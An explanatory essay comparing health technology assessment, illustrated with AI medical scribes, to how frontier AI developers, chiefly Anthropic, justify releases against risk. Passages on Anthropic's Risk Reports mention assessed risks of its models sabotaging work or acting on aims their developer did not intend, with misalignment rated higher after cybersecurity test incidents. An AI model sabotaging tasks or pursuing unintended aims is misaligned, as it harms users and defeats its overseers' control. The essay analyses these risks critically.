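# Weighing unproven benefit claims against risk in AI deployment decisions

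## What is an unproven benefit claim, and how does health technology assessment treat one?

A benefit claim is a statement that using an AI system will produce a good outcome of some size for some group. Developers make such claims when they release a system, and governments repeat them when they buy or permit one, often before anyone has tested whether the outcome follows. Health systems have faced the same problem for decades and developed health technology assessment (HTA) to deal with it. HTA is the structured evaluation of a treatment, device or service to decide whether a health system should adopt or pay for it. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), set up in 1999, does much of this work and advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which new drugs to fund. HTA bodies can rarely wait for complete evidence. *A comprehensive algorithm for approval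 of health technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) observes that they increasingly make decisions close to the time a product is licensed, when the least evidence is available.

### One claim and its parts

In March 2025 Microsoft launched Dragon Copilot, an AI scribe, which listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Microsoft (2025) said that its voice products had saved clinicians an average of five minutes per encounter, and that this had made room for 13 more appointments per clinician per month. Both figures come from Microsoft's own survey of 879 clinicians who used DAX Copilot, an earlier scribe that is now part of Dragon Copilot. In its press release for the launch, Microsoft worded the claim a little more carefully, saying that clinicians were "reporting" five minutes saved. Public buyers have since made similar claims. NHS England's *NHS backs AI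 notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) puts the saving at up to two or three minutes per consultation, with the time going to other patients.

The claim that AI scribes benefit patients depends on at least four things. The software must be able to turn a conversation into a usable note (capability). Clinicians must switch it on and rely on what it writes (use). They must then spend less time on paperwork (an intermediate effect). The time saved must go to patients who would otherwise have waited, and their health must be better as a result (the final outcome). Any of the first three can hold while the next one fails. Shand and Morris (2026), in *Ambient voice technology in health care*, an early report from a national evaluation of scribes in the NHS, place the weak point between the time saved and the final outcome. A doctor who saves two minutes per consultation may feel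 less exhausted, which has some value, but those minutes do not make room for another appointment unless somebody reorganises the clinic to combine them.

HTA has a vocabulary for these gaps, and scribes happen to illustrate nearly all of it.

Efficacy is whether something works under trial conditions. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026) asked nine family doctors to see role-played patients in a mock clinic in a Toronto laboratory, half the time with an AI scribe and half without. With the scribe, documentation (typing, handwriting and pasting) fell 69%, from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%. But the doctors then had to read and correct what the scribe had written. The time from the end of the conversation to the finished note rose from 155 seconds to 209, an increase just short of statistical significance. The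 whole visit was only about a minute shorter, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Effectiveness is whether something works in ordinary use. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use DAX Copilot, use a rival scribe, Nabla, or carry on as usual for two months, and used computer logs to measure the time they spent on notes. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time than the control group. The estimate for DAX users was 1.7% less, which the trial could not distinguish from no change. This is the same product whose users had told Microsoft that they were saving five minutes a visit. Low use may partly explain the results, since physicians turned on either scribe in only about a third of their visits.

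The comparator is what people would use or do if they did not adopt the technology. Leaving it out makes almost any new tool look better than it is. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* (Kanaparthy, Villuendas-Rey and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users cut their time in notes from 5.3 minutes per visit to 4.8. Over the same period, colleagues without the scribe went from 5.0 to 4.7. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute a saving of half a minute per visit to the scribe, but subtracting the change among colleagues without it leaves about twelve seconds. The same problem may affect one of the NHS's most striking results, a 13.4% rise in patients seen per emergency-department shift. TORTUS, the company that makes the scribe, says the figure compares 24 clinicians using the tool with a baseline from the three months before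 it arrived. Emergency departments change a good deal from one season to the next, so some of the rise may have other causes.

A surrogate outcome is a measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. Minutes spent on notes can stand in for patients treated, and a benchmark score can stand in for what an AI model will do for its users. Surrogates are quick and cheap to collect, which is a good reason to use them, but it also leads people to measure them instead of the real outcome. The best evidence on how far saving time on notes increases the number of patients treated comes from *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom got access to an AI scribe. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient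 care, a cut of about 10%, and delivered 0.49 more visits a week, a rise of 1.7%.

That comes to roughly two extra visits a month, compared with the 13 extra slots Microsoft claimed. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits added about one visit a week, which is still only a third of the claim. Microsoft's own figures also imply that less than half of the saved time goes to extra visits. A clinician with 28 visits a week, the adopters' average before they got the scribe, would save about ten hours a month at five minutes per visit, while 13 twenty-minute slots take up a little over four. At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to adopt the scribe, so the study would overstate its effect if doctors signed up just as their practices were growing. Visits are also only a surrogate outcome, and Rotenstein and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the additional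 patients ended up healthier.

### What "unproven" means

An unproven benefit is a claimed benefit that nobody has yet shown with evidence adequate for the decision, though it may still be real. In the randomised trial, the plausible range for DAX ran from a 9.4% cut in note-writing time to a 5.9% increase, so the data are compatible with an effect as large as Nabla's. Failing to show that DAX saves time is a weaker finding than showing that it does not. Physicians in both scribe groups also scored better than the control group on a questionnaire about stress and burnout. The researchers want larger trials before anyone relies on that result, but it illustrates how a tool could be worth having for another reason even if a claim about treating more patients failed.

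Whether evidence is "adequate for the decision at hand" depends on the consequences of being wrong. A survey of satisfied users is probably enough for a clinic to try a scribe for a month, if it can cancel afterwards. The same survey is far from enough for a health service to train fewer doctors on the assumption that scribes will let its existing doctors see more patients.

HTA still gives weight to an unproven benefit. In *Coverage with evidence development, only in research, risk sharing or patient access* (2012), Walker, Sculpher and colleagues compare a hypothetical new treatment with an old one, where the results of both depend on an unknown with four equally likely values. In three of the four cases the new treatment is no better than the old, but in the fourth it is so much better that its average is higher, at 7.5 units of health against 7. A decision-maker who required proof that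 the new treatment was better, or even better-than-even odds, would reject it and lose an average of half a unit of health per comparison. HTA bodies therefore start from the expected result and treat the uncertainty around it separately.

### Three decisions

Three different parties may have to act on a benefit claim, and they are not answering the same question.

A licensing regulator decides whether a product may go on the market. For drugs, this has traditionally meant using evidence on safety and efficacy to judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms for the person who takes them. A health technology assessment (HTA) body, acting for whoever pays, decides whether the product is worth more than what it displaces. Walker and colleagues describe this test as a "fourth hurdle" that many health systems added as their costs rose. The developer decides whether to release the product in the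 first place.

A regulator and an HTA body can look at the same evidence and rightly reach different decisions about a drug, because it may do its patients more good than harm and still cost so much that other patients lose more than these ones gain. A payer deciding at launch also typically has little evidence of how the product performs in routine use or against existing treatments because, as Walker and colleagues point out, companies collect the evidence that regulators require.

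The developer usually knows the product best and decides first. It is paid when customers buy, whether or not the promised outcome follows, and its accounts do not include the losses of people who went without care because the money was spent on the product. A conscientious developer can try to consider those losses, but an ordinary sale does not oblige it to.

A benefit claim for a scribe can pass through these decisions without being tested. The 19 suppliers on NHS England's registry certify themselves against standards for clinical safety, technology and data protection. Each hospital or practice then buys under its own governance. The local buyer has to judge whether a scribe leads to more patients treated and whether that is worth the price, and may have little evidence besides the supplier's figures.

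### The net health effect

To compare what a technology gives with what it displaces, HTA needs both in the same unit. The usual one is the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY): a year in full health counts as 1, and a year at half that quality of life counts as 0.5. On a fixed budget, money spent on a new technology is money that some other service does not get, and the health which that service would have produced is the real cost. So:

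net health effect = health gained − (added cost ÷ k)

Here k is the threshold, the amount of money the health system spends to produce one unit of health elsewhere. The health gained is the gain over the comparator, minus any harm to patients.

Suppose a developer claims that its product will produce 100 units of health at an added cost of £1 million, in a system where k is £20,000. The £1 million would have bought 50 units elsewhere, so the claimed net gain is 50 units. If the product actually produces only 40, adopting it leaves the system 10 units worse off, even though the product works and its users benefit. Adoption breaks even when the product produces 50 units, so the developer could have overstated the benefit by a factor of two before adoption became a mistake. Working out that margin is often more useful than arguing over whether the claim is "proven".

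The answer depends heavily on k, whose value is disputed in England. At £25,000 the disappointing product with a true gain of 40 breaks exactly even, and at £15,000 it loses about 27 units. Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Population-health impact of new drugs*, applied the formula to 183 drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. They estimated that the drugs had produced 3.75 million QALYs at an additional cost of £75.1 billion. Using the UK health department's figure of £15,000 for k, they calculated that the same money would have produced 5 million QALYs in existing services, which makes a net loss of 1.25 million. With k at £20,000, existing services would have produced almost exactly as many QALYs as the drugs did.

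NICE's limit was previously £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. This limit governs what the NHS will pay for health gains, and need not match the value of the care it gives up to pay for them. In 2026, following a government decision, NICE raised the range to £25,000 to £35,000 for technologies in its main appraisal programme, and it expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result. The rise formed part of a trade deal with the United States. Cross, Claxton and Hill argue in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (2026) that the deal's extra spending on drugs, without new money to cover it, will lead to about 229,000 excess deaths by 2036. Even if that number is imprecise, the logic behind it is sound, because raising the price a payer will accept does not make the displaced care less valuable.

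Applying the formula to a scribe mostly shows what evidence is missing. Shand and Morris found that evaluations rarely go beyond time savings, so an analyst would have to assume the health gain. Entering the saved minutes as a reduction in cost does not solve this, because a hospital that pays its doctors the same salaries as before has released no cash. It only moves the unproven assumption from the formula's health term to its cost term. The analyst also cannot count the same minute as both rest for a doctor and an appointment for another patient.

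### Two ways to be wrong

A decision-maker who is unsure of a product's true gain can err by adopting it or by refusing it. Claxton and colleagues note that approval may waste resources if the expected gain never arrives, while rejection may deny patients a valuable treatment. HTA measures both losses in the same unit. In the example above, adopting the product when its true gain is 40 loses 10 units, and refusing it when its true gain is 100 gives up 50.

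Because the second mistake loses five times as much as the first, a payer choosing only between yes and no should adopt the product if the full claim has more than a one in six chance of being true, even if the payer thinks the developer is probably exaggerating. That threshold depends on how poorly the product performs if the claim is false. If the disappointing product produced no health at all, adopting it would lose 50 units, and the claim would need a better than even chance of being true.

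Patients who miss out on a good treatment because a payer refused it may never hear that it existed, and patients whose care was cut to pay for a poor one cannot trace their loss to that purchase. Besides approving or rejecting a technology, HTA bodies can allow it only in research (OIR), meaning inside a study that tests it, or approve it with research (AWR), meaning general access while a study runs. Which of these two is better depends partly on the value of information, the expected gain from deciding after more evidence has come in.

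## Where do benefit claims enter decisions to release frontier AI?

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, decide whether to release them. Each large developer has written a framework for this decision, which lists the dangers it will test for and the safeguards it must have before release. The frameworks cover risk carefully and at length, but benefits appear in them mostly as the reason for building AI at all. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best case to study because since February 2026 it has required itself to explain at regular intervals whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

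### Release by threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Once a model reaches the "High" level in an area such as biology, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides whether to deploy the model and accepts any remaining risk. The leaders may well consider the model's benefits, but the framework does not require them to record what benefits they expect or how they know.

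The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly allows a model that reaches a "critical capability level" to be released to the public only after an internal governance body has accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. In the first version, from May 2024, Google DeepMind acknowledged that safeguards can slow innovation and narrow access, and wanted to balance these drawbacks against the reduction in risk, which makes benefits part of the choice of safeguards.

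Meta was more open about weighing benefits against risks, writing in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 (the predecessor of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework) that it would consider both when deciding how to develop and release advanced AI. But its rules for stopping depended on risk alone. Meta would halt development of a model at "critical" risk and would not release one at "high" risk until it had reduced the risk to "moderate".

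Under rules of this kind, whether a developer may release a model depends on its risk, regardless of how valuable it is. Benefits still affect where the threshold is set, because tolerating even a small chance of thousands of deaths makes sense only if AI brings something in return. Whoever sets the threshold therefore assumes that AI is beneficial in general, but nobody has to check that a particular model is. A drug regulator, by contrast, wants evidence that the individual drug works.

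### What Anthropic requires of itself

Anthropic used to have a framework of the same type, which committed it to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that the overall danger depends on all developers. Anthropic reasoned that if one company paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy still includes the industry-wide safeguards that Anthropic considers necessary, but as recommendations that the company cannot promise to follow alone.

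A company that no longer has a fixed limit needs another way to justify going ahead, and the new "risk-benefit determination" roughly serves that purpose. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes that "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits" and, if so, why. Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as the current policy (Anthropic, 2026).

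The policy contains very little about how to make this determination. For risks, Anthropic has to set out its threat models, the test results for each model covered, the safeguards and their effectiveness, and the remaining danger. The policy has no matching list for benefits. Anthropic does not have to name a comparator, put benefits and risks into a common unit, or meet any standard of evidence. A health technology assessment (HTA) body would not accept a drug company's submission with these omissions.

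The determination also need not coincide with a release, because Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks but need not reassess the benefits. Anthropic can therefore release a model months before it next has to explain why the benefits justify the risks, and that explanation may cover many models at once.

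Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide on any development or deployment that follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the Trust don't have to agree unless "marginal risk analysis" played a major role in the decision. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little risk because other companies' models pose similar dangers.

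Anthropic must also produce a separate benefits analysis if it has concluded that systems like its own impose a high absolute level of risk across the industry and it is justifying its decision partly by marginal risk. It then has to describe the benefits, "if any", of keeping its existing models available or pushing capabilities further, including benefits to its mission, safety research and influence on policy. It must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and list what it has done to warn the public. Under this wording, Anthropic would have to produce the analysis, but would not need the board or the Trust to approve the result, if marginal risk played only a minor part in the decision.

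A more serious problem is that the policy defines marginal risk but does not require Anthropic to count only marginal benefit. If rivals would supply most of the same risk, they would probably supply most of the same benefit too. Suppose nine-tenths of both would exist without Anthropic. Comparing the remaining tenth of the risk with the whole benefit would make the ratio of benefit to risk look ten times better than it is.

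Anthropic also does not have to estimate what people lose when it holds a model back. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. That may well be the right decision, but a health technology assessment (HTA) would still include the benefits lost during the pause.

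### The February verdict

Anthropic made its first determination in its February 2026 *Risk Report*. It assessed four dangers: sabotage by its own models, runaway automation of research, the use of its models to make known chemical and biological weapons, and their use to make novel ones. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the other three as very low. Given these ratings, the company concluded that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep it in a position to do "a number of potentially beneficial activities".

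This claim is about the company as a whole, since the report covers all of Anthropic's activities together. The comparison would be with a world in which Anthropic was not a frontier developer. Anthropic groups the benefits under three aims: giving priority to especially beneficial uses of AI, making responsible practices practical, and informing the world about AI. Only the first is mainly about what people get from using Claude. The other two concern Anthropic's effect on other companies, governments and the public. The claim is also qualified by the word "potentially", and being in a position to do good is closer to a capability than to an outcome, such as a patient getting an earlier appointment.

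The benefits section begins on page 87 and ends by page 91, and the determination takes up less than a page. This brevity is defensible if the risks really are low, because a developer whose models pose almost no danger needs only modest evidence that they do some good. But it makes the determination depend almost entirely on the risk ratings.

Anthropic later corrected one of those ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) covers the company's August disclosure of the error. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, and it thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.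 It still changed its February rating for the risk its models had posed from very low to low, and said that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely.

Perhaps the correction should not have changed the February cost-benefit verdict, since low risks may still be worth taking. But without knowing the size of the benefit, we can't tell how much risk it could outweigh, or how far Anthropic could have overstated the benefit before going ahead became a mistake.

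### The August list

By August, Anthropic had also raised its rating for the risk of misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) from very low to low, explaining that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to misalignment. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the main items in the report's section on benefits. Anthropic again concluded that continued development passes a cost-benefit test, although Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the balance could shift.

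Most items on Mowshowitz's list are things Anthropic does. Anthropic's separate *2026 Public Benefit Report* gives more examples of what people have done with Claude. The table sorts some items from both into inputs (what the company does or provides), uses (what people do with the models, including work they finish faster) and outcomes (a change in somebody's health, safety or life).

| Claimed benefit | Publication | Kind | What remains to be shown |
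|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting safety laws such as California's SB 53 | August Risk Report | Input | That the support helped to pass them, and that they reduce harm |
| Publishing information about models, safeguards and risks | August Risk Report | Input | That other developers or governments acted on it |
| Research on model character, alignment and welfare | August Risk Report | Input | That it made models safer, at Anthropic or elsewhere |
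| Delaying the Mythos Preview model and offering it to selected organisations to secure their software | August Risk Report | Input, leading to use | That attackers did less damage as a result |
| Finding more than 33,000 serious software flaws | Public Benefit Report | Use | How many flaws their owners fixed before anyone exploited them |
| Writing a World Health Organization report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a day | Public Benefit Report | Use | That the response was quicker and fewer people fell ill |
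| Clinic dashboards in Burkina Faso that flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases | Public Benefit Report | Use | That more patients received treatment |
| A worker in Colombia who cooked with their mother instead of finishing tasks | Public Benefit Report | Outcome | How common such gains are, and what users lose |

The health examples are more informative than a benchmark score because they describe real organisations doing useful work. But like most of the evidence on AI scribes, they don't report what happened to the patients. The one clear outcome in the table is a single person's account from Anthropic's survey of what 81,000 Claude users wanted from AI. Such accounts show that someone benefited, but they can't show how large the benefit is on average.

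The list of benefits also includes Anthropic's robust safeguards. The risk ratings already describe the danger that remains with these safeguards in place, so counting the safeguards as a benefit too would credit Anthropic for them twice. They would be a separate benefit only to the extent that they made other developers' models safer, for example because a rival copied them.

A large part of Anthropic's case is that it can make other companies safer, through what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose it for that reason and tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can exert the same kind of pressure. The effect is stronger when Anthropic leads the field, which gives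 it a reason to build models as capable as anyone's. Amodei's evidence is mostly experience from recruitment, which makes the mechanism plausible but does not measure how much safer other companies have become.

Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. According to Mowshowitz, other developers train their models on Claude's outputs, use Claude in their own research and pick up Anthropic's ideas. He adds that Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment and that rivals who fall behind push harder. Building leading models therefore produces both the main claimed benefit and a major drawback. An estimate of the net effect would have to subtract the drawback from the benefit, and it is uncertain whether the result would be positive.

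Amodei also thinks that asking whether AI's benefits are worth its risks is fundamentally the wrong approach, because the risks depend on how people build the technology. They do, but cost-benefit analysis can account for that. An analyst can compare releasing a model now with releasing it later, behind stronger safeguards, or to fewer users, and assess the risks and benefits of each option. This would be more useful than a single verdict on everything Anthropic does. It would also suit the company's most capable internal model, known only as Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release. Any public benefit from Model 2 must come through Anthropic's own research and products, so benefits to Claude's present users cannot justify Model 2's risks.

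The risks can be roughly quantified. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reckons that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. It treats 0.2% a year as a high estimate for a catastrophe from novel weapons, and expects such a catastrophe to be at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19. These figures give an expected loss about twice as large as in the COVID-19 example. If AI models increased the probability of such a catastrophe by a tenth, the additional cost would be tens of billions of dollars a year. The one-tenth increase is only an illustration, and Mowshowitz thinks 0.2% is too low to be a high estimate. His list of benefits includes no figures that an analyst could compare with this cost.

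### Who checks the benefit side?

Mowshowitz writes of the cost-benefit conclusion, "They would think that. Obviously they cannot be objective about this." He still sees both sides of the argument and gives Anthropic credit for several of the items, which he considers far more than nothing, though much less than he had hoped for. Anthropic's own wording offers a partial reply. Its February conclusion is based first on the finding that risks are low, so the company was not using large benefits to excuse a large danger. That reply has become weaker as the risk ratings have risen.

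Other AI developers have the same conflict of interest, but Anthropic's is now unusually large. The executive who gives final approval to the determination runs a company whose value depends on continuing to develop and sell AI. In *AISN #86*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on November 19, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before, critics published a statement on the risks the company was taking, which has since gathered more than 1,000 signatures. The Center led that campaign, so it is not a neutral observer.

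Outside review could help, and Anthropic's policy provides for some. Under the policy, an external reviewer will address whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong the reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, and how to reduce the risks further. The policy does not list evidence of benefit. A reviewer may dispute any of the report's key claims, which would include the claim that benefits justify the risks, but Anthropic chooses reviewers for their expertise in dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a weapon. They may not know how to test whether a model has improved anyone's health.

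The published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports cover only risk. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto that second review but removed nothing from it.

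A full external review is required only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research, as the policy defines it, and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time, including one that covers the benefits, but it had not requested any review for the August report when that report came out.

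### The European rule

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the safety duties in the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta declined. Under Commitment 4 of its safety and security chapter, a company may go ahead with developing, marketing or using a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. These large-scale dangers always include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

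The company writes its own acceptance criteria. For the four dangers that every signatory must assess, it defines measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do. It may also use the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or "other suitable metrics". It must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and justify how its criteria keep the risks acceptable. If a model fails the criteria, the company must restrict it, withdraw it or add safeguards until the risk is acceptable.

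Commitment 4 does not mention benefits. They could still influence decisions, because it does not specify what counts as "acceptable", and a company convinced that its models do great good may set its tiers to allow more risk. But once the company has set them, the Code provides no step at which a large benefit can offset a risk above the limit. The threshold frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same structure, but under the Code a public authority can question where the company set the threshold.

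Anthropic could meet its own policy's requirements for continuing without meeting Europe's. Suppose it found that the absolute risk from systems like its own was high, but decided to continue because its own contribution to that risk was small and its work was beneficial. Its policy would permit this with the approval of its board and the Trust. In Europe, it would still have to determine that the risks from its model were acceptable, and its analysis of the benefits would not satisfy that requirement. In the policy, Anthropic says it will respond in separate documents where the law requires more.

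## What would count as evidence that an AI system delivers its benefit?

Neither Anthropic's policy nor the European Code sets a standard of evidence for benefits. Health technology assessment (HTA) and much of medicine share one called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating how far to trust a finding. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries have endorsed it or use it.

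People who use GRADE rate how certain they are that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold, for example that a treatment prevents at least ten deaths per 1,000 patients. They rate their certainty for each outcome separately, as high, moderate, low or very low. A single trial of an AI scribe could therefore provide high-certainty evidence about time spent on notes and low-certainty evidence about burnout.

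### Where the rating starts

The initial certainty rating depends on the study's design. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts randomised trials at high certainty. Observational studies that compare treated and untreated people start at low, because the two groups may differ in ways nobody measured. A study with no comparison group almost always ends up at very low, which is where Microsoft's survey of clinicians who used its scribe belongs.

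Expert opinion is not a separate level of evidence. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of guideline recommendations labelled as expert opinion, which found that most of them rested on indirect evidence, such as results from a related disease. An expert's forecast that AI will improve health is likewise about as credible as the evidence the expert has seen for it. Clinical experience counts as evidence, but usually of very low certainty.

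Evidence that starts with a low rating can rise by one level if a well-run observational study finds that a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and by two levels if the change is fivefold, because hidden differences between groups rarely produce effects that large. The rating can also rise if there is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment goes with more of the effect.

The study by Rotenstein and colleagues seems to contain such a gradient, since clinicians who used their scribe most gained more visits than adopters in general. But Guyatt and colleagues show how a gradient can mislead. Several studies found that pancreatic cancer was more common among people who drank more coffee, but the cause was smoking, and heavy smokers drank more coffee. Clinicians who are expanding their practices may similarly have more reason to use a scribe. The average gain of 1.7% in visits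 is also far too small to raise the rating, so the best evidence that scribes lead to more visits is still rated low.

Some harms are easier to establish than benefits. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000. Guyatt and colleagues accept this figure without a control group because perforations hardly ever happen otherwise. Similarly, if a scribe's supplier leaked recordings of consultations, the scribe's involvement would be clear without a control group. A rise in the number of patients treated would be harder to attribute to the scribe because it could have many other causes.

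### Five reasons to lower it

GRADE users then look for reasons to trust the evidence less. They have many to consider for the claim that scribes let a health service treat more patients.

Risk of bias comes from flaws in how researchers ran a study. In a scribe trial, researchers can't hide from physicians whether they have a scribe. Knowing this probably has little effect on computer logs of the time physicians spend on notes, but it could easily affect their answers to a questionnaire about stress. In the randomised trial of the DAX and Nabla scribes, a GRADE user might therefore lower the rating of the evidence on burnout but not of the evidence on time. The direction of the bias also matters. If enthusiasm for a new tool would exaggerate its effect and a trial still finds almost none, the bias is no reason to doubt the result.

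Inconsistency is unexplained variation in results between studies. In *Core GRADE 3*, Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025) recommend that reviewers write down possible explanations beforehand, ideally no more than three, and predict the direction of each one's effect. For AI scribes, an obvious prediction is that clinics whose doctors use the software more often save more time. If that is right, reviewers can rate the evidence for heavy and light users separately. If large differences remain unexplained, they lower the rating. The results for DAX and Nabla aren't yet clearly inconsistent, because their ranges of plausible effects overlap.

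Evidence is indirect when the people, product, comparator or outcome in a study differ from those in the question. Whether they differ often depends on who is asking. Guyatt and colleagues discuss a trial of more than 84,000 people, only some of whom were invited to have a colonoscopy. The invitation reduced colorectal cancer by 18%, but many people ignored it. For Norwegians who had the screening, the estimated reduction was 45%. A government planning a screening programme needs the 18% figure, while a person deciding whether to have a colonoscopy needs the 45% figure. The physicians in the scribe trial used the software in only about a third of their visits, so its results are direct evidence for a hospital that expects similar use but indirect evidence for a doctor who would use it at every visit.

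Evidence is also indirect when a trial compares a product with the wrong alternative. Seven of 49 American trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, began enrolling patients into a control group after another trial had shown that a better treatment existed. Drug companies were the main funders of all seven. A company selling an AI scribe could similarly compare its product with typing, even though many of its customers already use dictation software.

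Imprecision depends on chance and sample size. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends lowering the certainty rating when the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of plausible effects, crosses the smallest difference that people would care about. In trials of steroids for pneumonia, the best estimate was 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52 fewer. That interval is a reason to lower the rating if the smallest important difference is 10 fewer deaths, but not if it is 5, because the whole interval is above 5. Suppose a hospital considers any change in note-writing time under 5% unimportant. The interval for DAX ran from a 9.4% cut to a 5.9% increase, so it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. That would usually lower the rating by two levels, leaving only low certainty even for the conclusion that DAX makes little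 difference.

Publication bias arises when researchers or companies publish good results and leave bad ones unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues describe 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor reading the journals would have found 48 apparently positive trials and three others, when the real split was nearly even. Researchers could detect this because the FDA had a list of the trials. If a company selling AI scribes runs pilots in ten clinics and publishes the best two, outsiders may have no list that shows the other eight. Guyatt and colleagues especially suspect publication bias when the studies are all small and mostly funded by industry.

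The final rating limits how firmly anyone should recommend the product. In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt and colleagues (2025) generally reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty. When certainty is low, they make a "conditional" recommendation, which is weaker and does not require anyone to collect more data. The evidence on extra visits would support at most a conditional recommendation for scribes.

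### How much evidence for which product?

GRADE helps an assessor judge the evidence that exists. In England, NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) sets out how much evidence a company should have for a digital product. NICE sorts products into three tiers by what they are for, and asks for evidence in proportion to the potential risk to patients and other users.

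| Tier | What the product does | NICE's examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Saves money or staff time, with no direct health effect that anyone could measure in individual users | Electronic prescribing without advice on individual patients; managing non-clinical staffing |
| B | Helps people to communicate about care, keep a health diary or follow general health advice | Messaging apps; mood diaries; sleep advice |
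| C | Informs or drives clinical decisions, diagnoses a condition or treats one | Blood pressure records for later review; triage using patient data; analysis of images in acute stroke |

Risk also rises within tier C. For a serious condition, NICE suggests that software which only informs later decisions would probably fall into Class 1, the lowest-risk class in the UK's medical device rules. Software that drives the next decision would be in Class 2a, and software that diagnoses the condition in Class 2b. If the condition is critical, each moves up a class.

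A scribe that only drafts notes would probably belong in tier A. If the supplier adds a feature that suggests a diagnosis or the next test, the software moves to tier C, and the supplier needs evidence about its effect on care. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to place because NICE classifies products by their intended purpose, and a chatbot may not have one. A doctor might use the same chatbot to write a letter and to interpret symptoms.

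The tiers follow the risk to patients, so a product can claim a very large benefit but face light evidence requirements. For example, a scribe falls in tier A, even though the promise that it will get more patients treated is really a claim about health. NICE partly makes up for this by asking separately for economic evidence in proportion to the money at stake, which would be considerable in a national purchase. But buyers do not have to use the framework, and meeting it does not earn a company NICE's endorsement. In 2022 NICE expected to review the standards every year, but in May 2026 it still listed August 2022 as the latest update. That version does cover software whose performance changes over time.

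### A benchmark score is a surrogate

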